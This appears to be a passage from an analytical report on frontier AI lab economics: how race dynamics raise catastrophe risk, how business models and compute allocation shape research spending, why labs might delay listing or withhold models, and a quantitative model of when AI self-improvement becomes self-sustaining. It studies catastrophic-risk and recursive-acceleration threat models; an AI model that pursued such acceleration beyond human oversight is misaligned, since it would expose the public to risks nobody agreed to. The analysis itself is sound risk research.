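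The example is still useful for testing the excuse that somebody else will do it anyway. If one of the three labs alone slows to the common pace, its rivals cut research from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That reduction is substantial, though only about a quarter of what all three could achieve together. The lab that slows down gives up most of its chance of winning the market.

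Requiring every lab to raise its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its compute lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54 percent, partly because the labs respond by racing faster.

### The firm takes the prize and everyone shares the loss

None of these models includes the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the race. Gan's common pace is best for the three labs, but it still carries a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. People who own no shares in the labs would face that risk too, and might want the labs to go much more slowly or stop.

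A firm can lose no more than it has, while the loss to everyone else is vastly larger. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is deciding whether to release a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Its expected loss is $1 million, which a successful product could earn back in hours. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) calculates that the same odds imply 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström warns that multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses is a disputed way to make decisions. But the company's loss is just as small relative to everyone else's at a 1 percent risk, which implies 80 million expected deaths.

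Miller compares a bad Foom to pollution, another harm that falls mostly on people outside the firm. A factory's owners usually gain nothing from the smoke itself, but in Miller's model the danger of Foom can help a firm raise money, because it replaces outcomes in which investors would have regretted buying the shares.

Ordinary accidents hurt a firm's own customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should lead AI companies to spend heavily on preventing many kinds of accident, since a safer product is often a better one. Preventing a rare catastrophe doesn't reliably give companies the same advantage, so a company can have an excellent record on everyday safety and still spend far too little on preventing the worst outcomes.

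### The people who decide

Self-preservation may not make company executives careful, even though they would suffer in a catastrophe too. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car, including the driver. Unlike the driver, who asks the passengers first, AI companies have not asked the public.

Häggström rejects the explanation that the executives don't know about the danger. In 2023, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", Amodei put the risk at 10 to 25 percent, and both signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Häggström suggests four other explanations, while admitting that it is risky to speculate about other people's psychology:

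- They believe that if they don't build it, someone else will.
- They believe that humanity will be better off if their own company gets there first.
- Their company's culture makes them confident that they can solve the safety problems in time.
- They respond to short-term pressures from the company and the market.

The argument in Miller's mine is that someone else will do it anyway, which is a weaker argument for the head of a leading lab than for a small investor. The industry's history supports the second explanation. DeepMind's founders set out to build superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this distrust is a form of enmity, and each split added a team. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "Saviour's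 Trap", in which a lab that invests more in safety research than its rivals can conclude that it has a duty to beat them.

Executives may also accept more risk than other people would. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that a 2 percent chance of extinction would not justify halting AI development, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström points out that such a limit cannot apply separately to every new model. If each release carried a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

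These explanations predict different responses if all the other labs agreed to stop. An executive who continued only because others would build superintelligence anyway would no longer have that reason. One who trusted only their own company to build it safely might see a chance to do so without competition.

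## What each business model rewards and where the computing power goes

How much a company would gain from racing depends on how it earns money. A more capable model may add little revenue for a search engine, which shows much the same advertisements beside a slightly better answer. But a company that sells AI programming can charge for work that its previous model could not do.

### Companies with other income

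Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $132 billion in profit on about $403 billion in revenue in 2025, and Meta made about $60 billion on $201 billion. Most of Alphabet's revenue and nearly all of Meta's came from advertising. An advertising business earns very little from each search, video or post, so any AI it adds has to be cheap to run. If an answer brings in two cents, a model that costs three cents to produce it loses money however good the answer is. For much of what these companies do, a small, fast model somewhat behind the frontier is worth more than the most capable one.

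Microsoft earns most of its money from software and cloud services. A better model lets it charge more for the assistants in its office programs, but it does not have to build that model itself because, according to the research firm Sacra, it has the right to resell OpenAI's models through 2032. Amazon needs the best model even less, because its cloud business makes money by renting computing power to other companies, including Anthropic. Amazon's own Ergo model was about six months behind the frontier in December 2026.

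All four companies still spend heavily. At the start of 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Microsoft spent $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, and some buys capacity that the companies rent to others, so the totals are a poor measure of how much each company wants its own frontier model.

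Fear of losing existing profits explains part of what established technology companies spend on their own models. If people ask a chatbot to find them a hotel, Google loses the chance to show them an ad beside its search results. Suppose Alphabet sees a 10 percent chance that a rival's AI will take half its annual profit. The expected loss is more than $6 billion a year, which could justify a large research budget even if a better model brought in no new customers. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reasoned similarly in 2025, saying that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that moving too slowly was the greater risk.

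The four companies also talk about superintelligence differently. In July 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly. He proposed to give everyone a personal version. That November, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence, which would stay under human control and work on problems such as medical diagnosis. Google DeepMind has long worked toward artificial general intelligence. Amazon has a laboratory with the same aim, but its cloud business gives it a more immediate way to profit from AI.

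Even a company that earns most of its money from advertising can profit from AI that improves AI. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, its system for discovering algorithms, had found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centers. The change recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing power, which is probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

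A secure income from elsewhere therefore has two opposite effects. These companies could stop racing and remain very profitable, but they could also pay for years of research that no customer had asked for, which a company that depends on AI sales would find much harder.

### Companies that sell AI

OpenAI and Anthropic earn money mainly from subscriptions and usage fees, which reward somewhat different models. A subscriber usually pays the same for ten questions a month as for a thousand, so the company wants a model good enough to keep that subscriber and cheap enough to run for the heaviest users. A customer who pays by usage pays more when the model does more work, so the company gains most from a model that customers trust with long jobs.

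A small gain in capability can bring in a lot of usage income. Suppose a programming job takes a person a day and costs the employer $500. An agent that does most of the job but leaves a hidden mistake may be worth little, because somebody has to check everything it did. If a slightly better model finishes the job reliably, the employer might pay $50 for that job and pay again for every similar one.

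Anthropic depends heavily on customers who can make this kind of comparison. In the year to September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000, according to Sacra. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of its revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. Businesses of this size can afford to test several models and move their work to the best one. They can leave at any time, while Anthropic still has to pay for its chips (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company warned in its prospectus that its success depends largely on continuing to develop "the most advanced and capable AI models" (Dotson, 2026, *Anthropic files S-1 paperwork for blockbuster AI IPO*).

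OpenAI has more kinds of income. Businesses supply over half of its revenue, and consumers supply most of the rest. By August 2026 it was also earning $1 billion a year from advertising. Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for OpenAI's 2026 inference spending, of which advertising at that rate would cover only about 7 percent. Advertising could one day make OpenAI more like Google, with a reason to prefer cheap models and less to lose if frontier models stopped improving, but it was still a long way from that.

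OpenAI has usually put the model first when it has had to choose. In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" that ranked improving ChatGPT above advertising and e-commerce (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman was '0%' excited to be a CEO*). OpenAI later closed its video generator, Sora, to free compute for coding. Altman thought Sora "would have been super successful" (Podcast Alpha, 2026, *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute*), so OpenAI must have expected coding to pay better. But the decision moved chips from one product to another, so it does not show that OpenAI values research above sales.

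Altman has also described a business that depends less on having the best model. According to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese report on a podcast interview from July 2026, Altman assumes that other companies will always offer good, cheap models. He wants OpenAI to sell AI as a platform on which others build. He argued that if revenue reaches trillions of dollars, even a modest profit margin would pay for training large models. In such a business, a lower running cost might be worth as much as a more capable model. But customers are unlikely to pay OpenAI trillions of dollars for what today's models can do.

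### Whose income would survive

If frontier progress stopped tomorrow, people would still search, shop, watch videos and use office software. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would keep most of their income, although their cloud revenue from AI labs would be at risk. They could also cut their research spending.

For a company that sells AI, the effect of no longer improving its models depends on whether its rivals stop too. If Anthropic alone stopped, its large customers could move to OpenAI or Google within months. If every frontier lab stopped, no rival would get further ahead, but developers behind the frontier could keep catching up. The best open-weight model was about three months behind in December, and its developer was charging half as much as Anthropic. Prices would probably fall once the cheaper models had caught up.

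Altman is more optimistic. *Altman谈下一代模型*, a Chinese report by 许 on another podcast interview, says Altman thinks OpenAI's existing models could support its products and revenue even if it released nothing new. That seems plausible for a while, because many businesses have only begun to use what existing models can do. It is less plausible over several years, because imitators could offer the same abilities for less.

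Anthropic's accounts make it possible to estimate how long a company like it could manage without growth. The table combines its October prospectus, which covered the first half of 2026, with the November 2 amendment, which added the third quarter.

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2026 | Third quarter | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 | 33.2 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 8.9 | 9.9 | 18.8 |
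| Compute as a share of revenue | 55% | 58% | 57% |
| Operating loss | 0.69 | 0.57 | 1.26 |

Revenue over the nine months was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to chips the company rented at short notice, but this is only part of the explanation. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), a Chinese report on the amendment, also mentions a noncash cost of about $2 billion for matching charitable donations. Without that cost, the quarter would have shown a profit of roughly $1.4 billion.

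Anthropic's accounts also show a much larger net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but about $94 billion of this came from revaluing notes and other financing as the company became more valuable, which has little to do with how the business performed. If one also leaves out share-based pay, non-cash donations and settlement costs, Anthropic made an operating profit of $4.1 billion, or 12 percent of revenue. Leaving out share-based pay is debatable, because staff would otherwise want cash. Either way, Anthropic was close to covering its costs, including research.

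Anthropic's future bills are a bigger problem. By the time it amended its prospectus, it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz found in the original. About $69.8 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027. At the third-quarter rate, revenue over that year would be $68 billion, which wouldn't cover those commitments, even before staff and other expenses.

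The shortfall would then grow. Anthropic expects about $447.5 billion of the commitments to fall due by the end of 2030. Over the four and a quarter years until then, revenue at the third-quarter rate would total about $289 billion, $158 billion less than the company would owe on those commitments, even before payroll. Anthropic has a large reserve to draw on. Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and in November it planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. It could also avoid some of the commitments, since about $213.8 billion of them carry a right to cancel or conditions that partners have not yet met.

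Anthropic could therefore survive for some time without growing, but it has bought far more computing power than its current business can pay for. It needs either much better models or many more customers for its existing ones. A company that had built up its computing power more slowly could take its time choosing between the two.

OpenAI plans to spend even further ahead of its income. According to Sacra, the Financial Times reported in September 2026 that the company expected to spend $278 billion more cash from 2026 through 2030 than it brought in. Investors will supply that money only if they expect revenue to keep growing quickly, so a long halt in frontier development would endanger OpenAI's funding well before all its existing customers left.

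### When a chip earns more in research

A company that is short of chips has to decide which customers or experiments go without. To maximize profit, it should move a chip from customers to research when the research's expected future profit exceeds the income it gives up. It should discount that future profit because money that arrives in three years is worth less than money now and may never arrive.

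Suppose a chip earns $30,000 a year from customers. If AI progress continues as usual, a year of research on the same chip adds $20,000 to the lab's expected future profit, so the lab should serve customers. But suppose AI is about to become good enough to speed up its own development, and an early lead would then grow. In that case, a year of research might be worth $200,000. If *q* is the lab's estimate of the chance that this is about to happen, the value of research on the chip is

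(1 − *q*) × $20,000 + *q* × $200,000.

The research is worth more than $30,000 once *q* is above about 5.6 percent. Two labs that want only profit and have the same chips and customers can therefore make different choices. A lab that puts the chance at 2 percent values the research at $23,600 and keeps serving customers, while one that puts the chance at 10 percent values it at $38,000 and moves the chip to research.

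A lab would not normally move every chip, because the first ones go to its best experiments and later ones to worse ideas. A simple formula shows how far it would go. Let *x* be the share of compute used for research, *M* the income if all the chips served customers, and *V* a measure of how valuable research is. If the lab's total gain is

*M*(1 − *x*) + *V* ln *x*,

the best share for research is *x* = *V*/*M*. Here *V* has a fairly intuitive meaning: a 1 percent increase in research compute adds 1 percent of *V* to expected future profit.

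Suppose *M* is $40 billion and *V* is $10 billion. The lab puts 25 percent of its chips into research and earns $30 billion from customers. If it comes to believe that self-improvement is near and doubles its estimate of *V*, it should put in 50 percent and let its income fall to $20 billion. If it doubles *V* again, it should stop selling altogether. Real customers would offer more for the remaining chips as they became scarce, so a lab would keep selling at higher values of *V* than the formula implies.

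The formula is sensitive to what research will be worth if AI begins to improve itself, which nobody can measure. A lab knows roughly what customers pay for a chip, but it has to guess the value of research. The labs that guess highest will move the most chips to research, and they may be the most mistaken. The formula also leaves out any harm to people outside the company.

A lab can often avoid choosing between research and sales by renting another chip. It should do so whenever either use is worth more than the rent, which is presumably why Anthropic paid for $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter. But suppliers cannot always provide more at short notice, and during a shortage a lab that does more research makes fewer sales. Altman says that OpenAI "badly undershot" its need for compute because the financial markets had frightened him into investing too little,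 according to Podcast Alpha.

When customers want less than a lab expected, compute could instead shift toward research, at least until the company had trouble paying its bills. The lab loses no income by running experiments on chips that nobody wants to rent, and if it has already signed the contract, it has to pay for them anyway. The other option is to find new customers for the chips, which OpenAI tried first. In the July interview, Altman recalled that the company had worried in early 2025 that revenue might grow too slowly to pay for its compute. It expanded into consumer apps and media partly to make use of the chips. Revenue then grew faster than almost anyone expected, and OpenAI cut back to its main business.

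### Where the chips go

The most detailed public estimate of how a lab uses its compute is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024. It put the company's compute spending at about $7 billion, including about $5 billion for research and development. Final training runs for released models took only about 10 percent of that research compute, and the rest went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

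This division matters because a final training run has a planned size, while a lab can nearly always think of more experiments. A lab can use extra research chips to test another training method the same day, without waiting for the next large model, and AI agents that propose and run experiments would give it even more ways to use them. 许 expects self-improving AI to greatly increase the demand for compute, because a lab with enough chips could try hundreds or thousands of versions of a training method and keep the best. This is a forecast, and many of those versions might teach the lab very little.

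Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $2 billion on serving customers in 2024, while Sacra puts OpenAI's inference costs at $8.4 billion in 2025. The two figures may not cover the same costs, but they suggest that this spending grew about fourfold in a year. The 2024 split between research and serving customers is therefore a poor guide to 2026. The split within research may have changed less, since OpenAI still needs many experiments for each model it releases.

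Sacra also reports that OpenAI had a gross margin of 33 percent, so the direct costs of providing its products were about two-thirds of revenue. Anthropic spent only 57 percent of its revenue on all its compute, including research, in the first nine months of 2026. One likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing. Those users may later subscribe or see advertisements, but for now serving them takes chips that researchers could use.

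Anthropic's total does not show how much of its compute went to research, but its prospectus does contain one figure on its own use of Claude. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, reports that the value of this use, at the prices customers pay, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling about once a month. In April, it first exceeded Anthropic's monthly spending on staff, excluding share-based pay.

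Neely warns that Anthropic did not spend this money, because it does not charge itself the full price for its own model. The figure is closer to a measure of lost sales. Anthropic gave up that much revenue if customers would have bought the same computing power at the listed price, but almost nothing if the chips would otherwise have stood idle. Anthropic was renting expensive extra compute in the third quarter, so it probably had few idle chips by then.

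Staff do not pay for Claude, so they may also use it wastefully, and some of the growth may come from their switching to more expensive models. But Anthropic could have limited internal use at any time, and it let that use keep doubling. It told investors that using Claude internally compounds the pace of its development. The company apparently expects the work to be worth more than the sales, as the rule predicts for a lab that thinks self-improvement may be near.

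The November amendment supports this interpretation. 吕 reports that Anthropic added a warning that it may soon reach a threshold in its own safety policy for AI-driven acceleration. The threshold is a rate of progress twice the average from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic had not concluded that any existing model had reached it. As in the earlier example, a company that expects to cross this threshold soon is likely to have a high *q*, and so a strong financial reason to move chips into research.

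### Why Altman would delay a share sale

A company that moves chips from customers to research loses revenue immediately and may gain profit years later. Its shareholders can see the lost revenue in the next quarterly report but can't yet verify the future profit. Pausing a training run for safety creates a similar problem, since it delays the next product and the benefit may be preventing an accident, which shareholders would not see.

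In an interview with the journalist Alex Heath recorded on September 1, 2026, Altman discussed OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, he said that getting AI safety right matters more than "any company's momentum". 许's report on the same pause adds that OpenAI moved a large amount of compute to alignment and safety monitoring. Altman said the company had slowed down because its models were improving too quickly for safety work to keep up, not because progress had stalled.

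In the interview that 许 describes, Altman also said he would prefer to delay OpenAI's initial public offering if recursive self-improvement arrived early. A listed company would face pressure to protect its share price just when it might need to pause training, even if that reduced short-term revenue. Later that month, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not list in 2026, according to 新智元's *突发，OpenAI今年不上市了！* (2026). Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

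*AI一旦开始自我进化，赚钱、上市都得让路*, a video summary from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, goes further. It describes labs moving compute from inference to training even if their revenue collapses, and postponing share sales. The summary does not attribute this plan to Altman or anyone else. 许 says Altman described a shift toward safety work, which is nearly the opposite of using chips that serve customers to speed up self-improvement.

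Staying private would make it easier for OpenAI to give up revenue, either to make its models safer or to build the next model sooner. Altman emphasizes safety. An investor who believed that self-improvement was near might welcome building the next model sooner, since the rule for allocating chips would then favor research.

Altman may have had other reasons to wait. He said in December 2025 that he was "0%" excited about running a public company, and a company expecting to spend $278 billion more than it brings in may not want to explain its losses to public shareholders every quarter. Conditions also worsened during the autumn. 吕 reports that OpenAI lowered the target for its next private funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and the valuation it wanted from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. Private investors can also pressure a company, especially one that will soon need more of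 their money.

Anthropic had much the same concerns about acceleration but went ahead with its share sale. It may worry less about shareholders because its founders control the votes. It also has to pay for those $895.4 billion of commitments.

### Selling the best model or keeping it

A lab that has trained an unusually capable model can sell it, keep it for its own researchers, or do both. Using a model internally does not use it up, so the choice matters only because customers and researchers compete for the same chips and because rivals can learn from a model once they have access to it.

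The usual argument for selling access to models is that research needs the money. Altman made this argument in July, describing income from inference as the way to pay for training. A lab with Anthropic's bills could hardly manage without that income. Selling also brings in feedback from users, which can help train the next model, and gives investors some evidence that the model is as good as the company claims.

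A model also loses value while the lab holds it back. If rivals are three months behind, a lab that waits three months to release its model may find a competitor already selling an equivalent one. It would then have missed its chance to charge the highest prices.

Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a month, and its successor, due in a year, would add another $1 billion a month. If the lab withholds the new model for three months to use the chips for research, it loses $3 billion. To recover that, it has to bring the successor forward by three months. It would therefore have to do six months' worth of research in those three months, twice the usual pace. Doubling the research chips would probably not achieve that, because later experiments tend to be less useful and some work cannot be hurried.

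The result changes if the successor is much more valuable. If it would add $5 billion a month, releasing it 18 days sooner would make up for the lost $3 billion, and research would need to go only 20 percent faster during the three months to achieve that. A lab therefore has a financial reason to withhold a model if it expects a sharp rise in value from one model to the next, but should sell if it expects each to be worth about as much as the last.

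Another reason to keep a model private is that competitors can use its answers to train a cheaper one, a practice called distillation. Altman would rather competitors did not distill OpenAI's models, but he said in July that this was not among his ten greatest worries. He expects OpenAI to earn enough from serving customers anyway. A smaller lab with fewer customers might worry more, because it would give up less income by keeping its model private and could lose its whole advantage by selling access to it.

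Safe Superintelligence, the startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has taken this approach furthest. It announced in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would sell nothing before then. It has since reportedly formed a partnership with Nvidia and plans to have ten times as much compute within a year, because it considers its research ready to expand. Investors have been willing to fund a company that keeps everything for internal use, though they have supplied far less than OpenAI or Anthropic spends.

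Labs may also withhold a model because it is dangerous, as Anthropic did when it limited access to Mythos Preview. Altman told Axios that he expects progress on safety to limit the pace from now on, and *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) describes companies slowing their releases so that their controls can catch up. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse, but the company's own agents can still use the model to build a more capable successor, so the gap between the best model on sale and the best one in the lab could grow. Pausing training, as OpenAI did in the summer, avoids this problem but loses more research time.

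So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have sold models close to the best they have. If one of them kept much more of its computing power for itself, its revenue would probably fall relative to its spending on compute. By Sacra's calculation, Anthropic earned $2.08 for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to the high price of its short-term chips. Its rapidly growing internal use of Claude would also lower the figure, and investors cannot separate the two effects without knowing how many of those chips served customers.

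## Whether commercial growth can become self-sustaining

A self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without more outside help, requires more than fast growth. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the effects inside a company would have to be to produce one, first counting only research and then adding customer revenue.

### The research loop

In the simplest version of the model, people do all the research. They find better algorithms, which raise algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency doubles when a lab can train an equally capable AI system with half the computing power. Each discovery can make the next one easier by giving researchers a better tool, or harder by using up an easy idea. In industries from farming to semiconductors, firms have needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady.

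The next version adds AI that helps with the research. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Suppose that a 1 percent rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8 percent, and that a 1 percent rise in capability raises the output of new improvements by 0.5 percent. A 1 percent rise in efficiency then raises the output of improvements by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 percent. The two effects multiply because the second step acts only on the capability gained in the first, so a weak effect at either step weakens the whole loop.

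Separate routes add up. If earlier discoveries also raise the output of improvements directly, by 0.3 percent, the total is 0.7. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

*d* + *m* × *n* > 1,

where *d* is the direct effect of earlier discoveries, *m* is the effect of efficiency on capability, and *n* is the effect of capability on research.

The total has to exceed one because growth is measured as a percentage. Once efficiency has doubled, a lab needs improvements twice as large to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. With a total of 0.7, doubling efficiency makes improvements only about 1.6 times as large, so growth slows and the next doubling takes about 23 percent longer. With a total of exactly one, each doubling takes as long as the last. With a total of 1.1, each takes about 7 percent less time. AI can therefore make research much faster even if the total stays below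 one.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently derives the same threshold by comparing how much each gain speeds up research with how much harder it makes the next gain. In Burtsev's model, fast progress does not prove that a company has crossed the threshold, because a large budget can also produce it. A company could also cross the threshold without noticing, since progress at a total of 1.01 looks almost the same as progress at 0.99 for a long time.

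### A threshold of 15 percent and an estimate of 9

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into the model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one score. One point is a small step, equal to the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the earlier trend on Anthropic's version of the index at about 15.5 points a year.

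Progress accelerates if a model that scores one point higher makes research more than about 15 percent more productive. This threshold rests on two estimates. First, across published models, scores rise by about 4.5 points with each doubling of training compute. If doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, one more point corresponds to roughly 15 percent more efficiency. Second, efficiency and total research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so labs have needed about 1 percent more effort for every 1 percent gain in efficiency. Keeping up the same percentage rate of improvement after a one-point gain therefore takes about 15 percent more research effort.

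The estimate of AI's contribution is cruder. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside an early version of Claude Code, and studies at the time did not clearly show that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Staff surveyed for Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Dividing 9 by 15 gives the research loop a strength of 0.6.

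The fourfold figure is the weakest number in the calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that respondents to such surveys are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a separate METR survey, technical workers estimated the gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Making staff faster also does not raise total research effort by the same amount, because experiments need chips too. Finally, the survey behind the fourfold figure concerned Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for a different model.

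The other inputs matter just as much. The table changes one of them at a time and recalculates the result with the same formula.

| Assumption changed | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Strength of research loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.6 |
| AI made staff 2 times as productive, not 4 | 15% | 4.4% | 0.3 |
| Research effort grew fivefold a year, not threefold | 23% | 9% | 0.4 |
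| Algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, not threefold | 7.3% | 9% | 1.2 |

The fivefold figure is only an illustration, but research effort has probably sped up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The tenfold figure is a published estimate that covers every stage of building a model. With that estimate substituted and nothing else changed, the loop would already be self-sustaining.

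An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose AI had doubled productivity by the twelfth point and doubled it again over the last four. Each of those four points would then have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that the effect of each point has been growing. Chan and colleagues agree, and cite higher estimates of the return to research than the one used here, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. If AI took over all the research, the return stayed that high, and nothing else held progress back, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. These return estimates are also very uncertain. For one of the three areas, the plausible range is 0.38 to 2.71.

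### Adding the customers' money

So far the model has kept computing power fixed, as if a better model brought in no money. A company that sells AI has further loops, because a more capable model brings in revenue, and the company can spend it in two ways:

- It can buy training compute and data, which make the next model more capable even if the algorithms stay the same.
- It can buy compute for experiments and for AI agents that do research, which leads to better algorithms.

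The strengths of these loops add to the strength of the research loop, and the total again has to exceed one. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the commercial loops, so the values for them here are only illustrative. If the research loop has its estimated strength of 0.6, the loop through training compute and data adds 0.3, and the loop through research compute adds 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. Neither the research loop nor the two commercial loops, which total 0.5, would be enough alone.

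An ordinary business can produce numbers like these. If one more point on the index raises a company's revenue by 4.6 percent, and the company uses the extra money to buy 4.6 percent more compute, the first commercial loop in the model has a strength of 6.5 × 0.046, or about 0.3. The 6.5 is the figure that produced the 15 percent threshold. If compute makes up two-thirds of research spending and salaries the other third, the second loop has two-thirds of that strength, or 0.2.

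Revenue has grown much faster than this. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. At 15.5 points a year, the 2025 growth works out to more than 10 percent per point. If better models caused even half of that growth, the illustration's assumption would hold.

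Model improvements may have caused less of the revenue growth than they seem to have. Many customers were still discovering what existing models could do, and would have kept signing up for a while even if the models had stopped improving. The growth rate has also risen partly because it combines two companies growing at different speeds. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, even if neither company speeds up.

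People inside the company could easily miss this kind of acceleration. The sales staff would see that a better model sold well, and the research staff would see that their agents were helping, but not enough on their own to set off runaway growth. Someone would have to add the effects together to notice that they exceeded one, and no ordinary business decision requires doing so.

### Why the commercial loops are slower

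Cunningham and colleagues left the commercial loops out of their calibration partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. A better algorithm can help with the next experiment as soon as it works, but a lab has to sell a better model to customers and spend the revenue on chips or data before that revenue improves anything. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

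The length of each trip around a loop limits how explosive the growth can be. In Burtsev's model, a system with a strength of 1.1 can increase the effect of a gain by at most 10 percent per trip, however much research it does. That is 21 percent a year if a trip takes six months, but only 5 percent a year if it takes two years. Ord shows that growth can go to infinity in finite time only if the length of the trips keeps shrinking toward zero, and the time needed to build a data center can't do that. Even the research loop is limited by training runs, some of which take three months or more.

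A single company can shorten the wait by renting chips that already exist, as Anthropic did at great expense in the third quarter, and by raising money from investors who expect future sales. Investors have funded most of the labs' spending, so spending can grow before the revenue that is supposed to drive it. It can also shrink before revenue does, because investors who lose confidence may withdraw before customers do.

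The industry as a whole cannot overcome a chip shortage by renting compute. The model assumes that a 1 percent rise in revenue buys 1 percent more compute, but when every lab is growing, they bid against one another for the same chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024, or growing 2.5-fold a year. That is down from about sixfold in 2023 and well below the growth of the labs' revenue. The 2025 growth rates for chip sales and revenue suggest that each 1 percent of extra revenue brings roughly 0.6 percent more compute. At that rate, the commercial loops in the illustration would shrink from 0.5 to 0.3, the total would be 0.9, and the acceleration would die out.

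The supply of compute for running AI agents looks better. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run them grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips run them better, but it expects this growth to slow. A lab may therefore find it easier to run more AI researchers than to run enough experiments for them.

Gains that pass between companies can also make up for weak loops inside each one. Researchers change jobs, labs publish some of their methods, and competitors buy the same tools. Suppose two similar labs each have a loop strength of 0.7 and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Burtsev's formula gives the pair a combined strength of 1.1. Either lab could truthfully report that its own research was not self-sustaining, even though together they had crossed the threshold.

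### Acceleration that customers would not pay for

The index treats capability as a single quantity, but AI could improve much faster at AI research than at the work most customers need. A research agent can change a training program, run it and see within hours whether the change made it faster. Few jobs in a hospital or law firm offer such a quick, clear test. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps find better algorithms and is all the research loop needs, from broad capability, which raises economic output.

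Algorithms could even improve faster and faster while growth in AI's usefulness to customers slows. Suppose the effects within research total 1.1, which is enough for algorithmic progress to accelerate, but each 1 percent rise in efficiency weakens the link between efficiency and broad capability by 0.2 percent, perhaps because labs run out of good data on practical work. The total for broad capability is then 0.9, so its growth slows.

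This would leave a company with much less reason to continue. Its AI would be getting better at building AI, but customers would not pay much more for the result, so the commercial loops would contribute almost nothing and the total in the illustration would fall back to 0.6. A narrow acceleration therefore needs a research loop that exceeds one without any contribution from sales. It also needs funding, and an owner interested only in profit would eventually ask what the research was bringing in. This fits Erdil and Barnett's view that the money is in ordinary jobs.

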